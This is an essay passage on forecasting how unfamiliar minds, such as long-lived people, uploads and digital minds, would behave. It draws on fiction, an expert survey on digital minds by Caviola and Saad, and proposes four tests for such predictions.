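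Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the founding text of the movement to freeze the dead and revive them later, shows how speculation can be uninformative. King and colleagues report that Ettinger wrote that revived couples would be "gradually improved in mentality and personality". "Improved" means only that the change would be good, which could describe people becoming kinder, more intelligent or more obedient. It is easy to feel confident about such a claim because readers can fill in whatever they would like to be true, and almost nothing that happened could show that Ettinger was wrong.

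Asking for details is a good way to find out what a speculative claim about an unfamiliar mind means, but each added detail makes the whole claim less likely. One can clarify the claim and still account for its lower probability by working out the details first and then estimating how probable each one is.

The details in fiction are poor evidence about unfamiliar minds. Writers do not even agree about whether people who live for centuries become cautious. In Isaac Asimov's novels, the long-lived Spacers are terrified of risk. Robert Heinlein's Lazarus Long has dangerous adventures for centuries, while many of his long-lived relatives become set in their ways. Poul Anderson's immortals in *The Boat of a Million Years* differ from each other and change over time. In *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, vampires who could live forever risk death by staying in the town where the vampire slayer lives.

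Even if all these writers agreed, we would not learn much, because they choose what makes a good story, and a man who stays safely at home for 900 years would make a dull one. Stories can still suggest possibilities that nobody had considered, which is one of the uses Currie describes. Stories are better evidence about language models, because the models are trained on them.

### Asking the experts

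We might instead ask people who have thought hard about the subject. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about *digital minds*, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasons.

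The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that this happens by 2030 was 20 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

These medians hide a good deal of disagreement. The table shows the median answers for 2040.

| Group | Median probability of digital minds by 2040 |
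|---|---|
| Researchers on digital minds | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy specialists | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 35% |
| No specific expertise | 31.5% |
| Professional forecasters | 15% |

The digital-minds researchers gave a probability more than three times as high as the professional forecasters did. The researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect digital minds soon may be more likely to study them. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since there were only seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. If they had recruited as many forecasters as digital-minds researchers, the overall median would probably have been lower.

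Participants sometimes misjudged their colleagues' views. On average, the AI specialists expected the median in their own group to be 32 per cent, but it was 50. The forecasters expected theirs to be about 30 per cent, but it was 15.

Agreement among experts is most convincing when they have reached it independently and have often learned whether their past judgments were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, but nobody has yet had it for a forecast about digital minds, and many of the experts surveyed will have read the same books. In a larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite, AI researchers and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. The researchers may be right, but it is hard to see what their expertise has added. Caplan's prediction that 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would side with him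 has a similar weakness, since none of them has studied an economy whose workers can be copied.

The survey is more useful for the reasons participants gave. Many thought digital minds were possible because they believe experience depends on how a system is organized. The sceptics doubted this, and some thought experience might require living tissue. These answers show what people would have to settle to agree. We can learn little from them about how a digital mind would behave, because the survey was mostly about whether and when such minds will exist and how well their lives will go. Most participants did, however, expect a sizeable number of digital minds to claim that they have experiences or deserve legal protection.

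### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any prediction of how an unfamiliar mind would behave:

1. **What mechanism do the known and unknown minds share?** The transport formula works only if the same causes operate in both, so a forecaster should be able to name one.
2. **Which other explanations would predict something different?** Currie cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that a theory's success is a reason to believe it only if we have a good survey of the alternatives.
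3. **Under what conditions should it come true?** Stating them keeps Nordmann's "if" in view.
4. **What would someone do differently if it were true?** The answer shows how precise the prediction has to be and how much effort it deserves.

Someone might predict that an upload who expects to be deleted tonight will care less about meeting useful strangers than one who expects to live for years. Carstensen and her colleagues found that people's goals depend on how much time they expect to have left, and a faithful upload would share whatever mechanism in the brain produces this effect.

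There are at least two rival explanations. One is that people's taste for new company depends on their age and experience. Another is that the copies regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. If either is right, two copies of the same upload should make the same choice whatever they expect. An owner could test this by starting two identical copies, telling only one that it will be deleted, and offering each an evening with either an old friend or a helpful stranger. If the copy that expected deletion chose the friend and the other chose the stranger, and this kept happening with copies of other people, it would be evidence against both explanations.

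The prediction assumes that the upload is faithful and unedited, believes what it is told, and sees deletion as its end. The upload should also be rested, because tiredness hid the effect in one of the human experiments. If these conditions hold, the prediction is probably right, though the human effect is not large or reliable enough to justify near certainty.

The answer could affect how a law treats consent. An upload might agree in the morning that a copy of her will spend the one day it exists meeting new clients. By the afternoon, the copy may want to see her sister instead. A law that treated the morning's agreement as final would ignore this predictable change of mind. Nobody needs to write that law yet, so the question justifies a few hours' thought and perhaps another experiment on humans, but not a large institutional effort.

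The familiar prediction that people who live for a thousand years will hardly dare to leave the house is based on a mechanism we share with them, the tendency to avoid losing what we value. But in the value-of-life model, this mechanism can produce anything from slight to extreme caution, depending on how heavily people discount the future, and it can even make them bolder with money.

The prediction doesn't specify how patient these people are, whether they have backups, or whether the risk is death or bankruptcy, so we can't decide between these possibilities. It is also too vague to help with a decision. A government that wanted to know how much an ageless population would pay for safer roads would learn only that it would pay more, and even that might be wrong if people had backups.

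A narrower version is much better. If a person has no backup, will not age, and cares about her life in 900 years almost as much as her life next year, she will probably give up a great deal to avoid a small risk of death. The conditions are explicit, and the prediction rules out its main rivals. It also shows that the government should first find out how much people care about distant years of their own lives, which psychologists could start measuring now.
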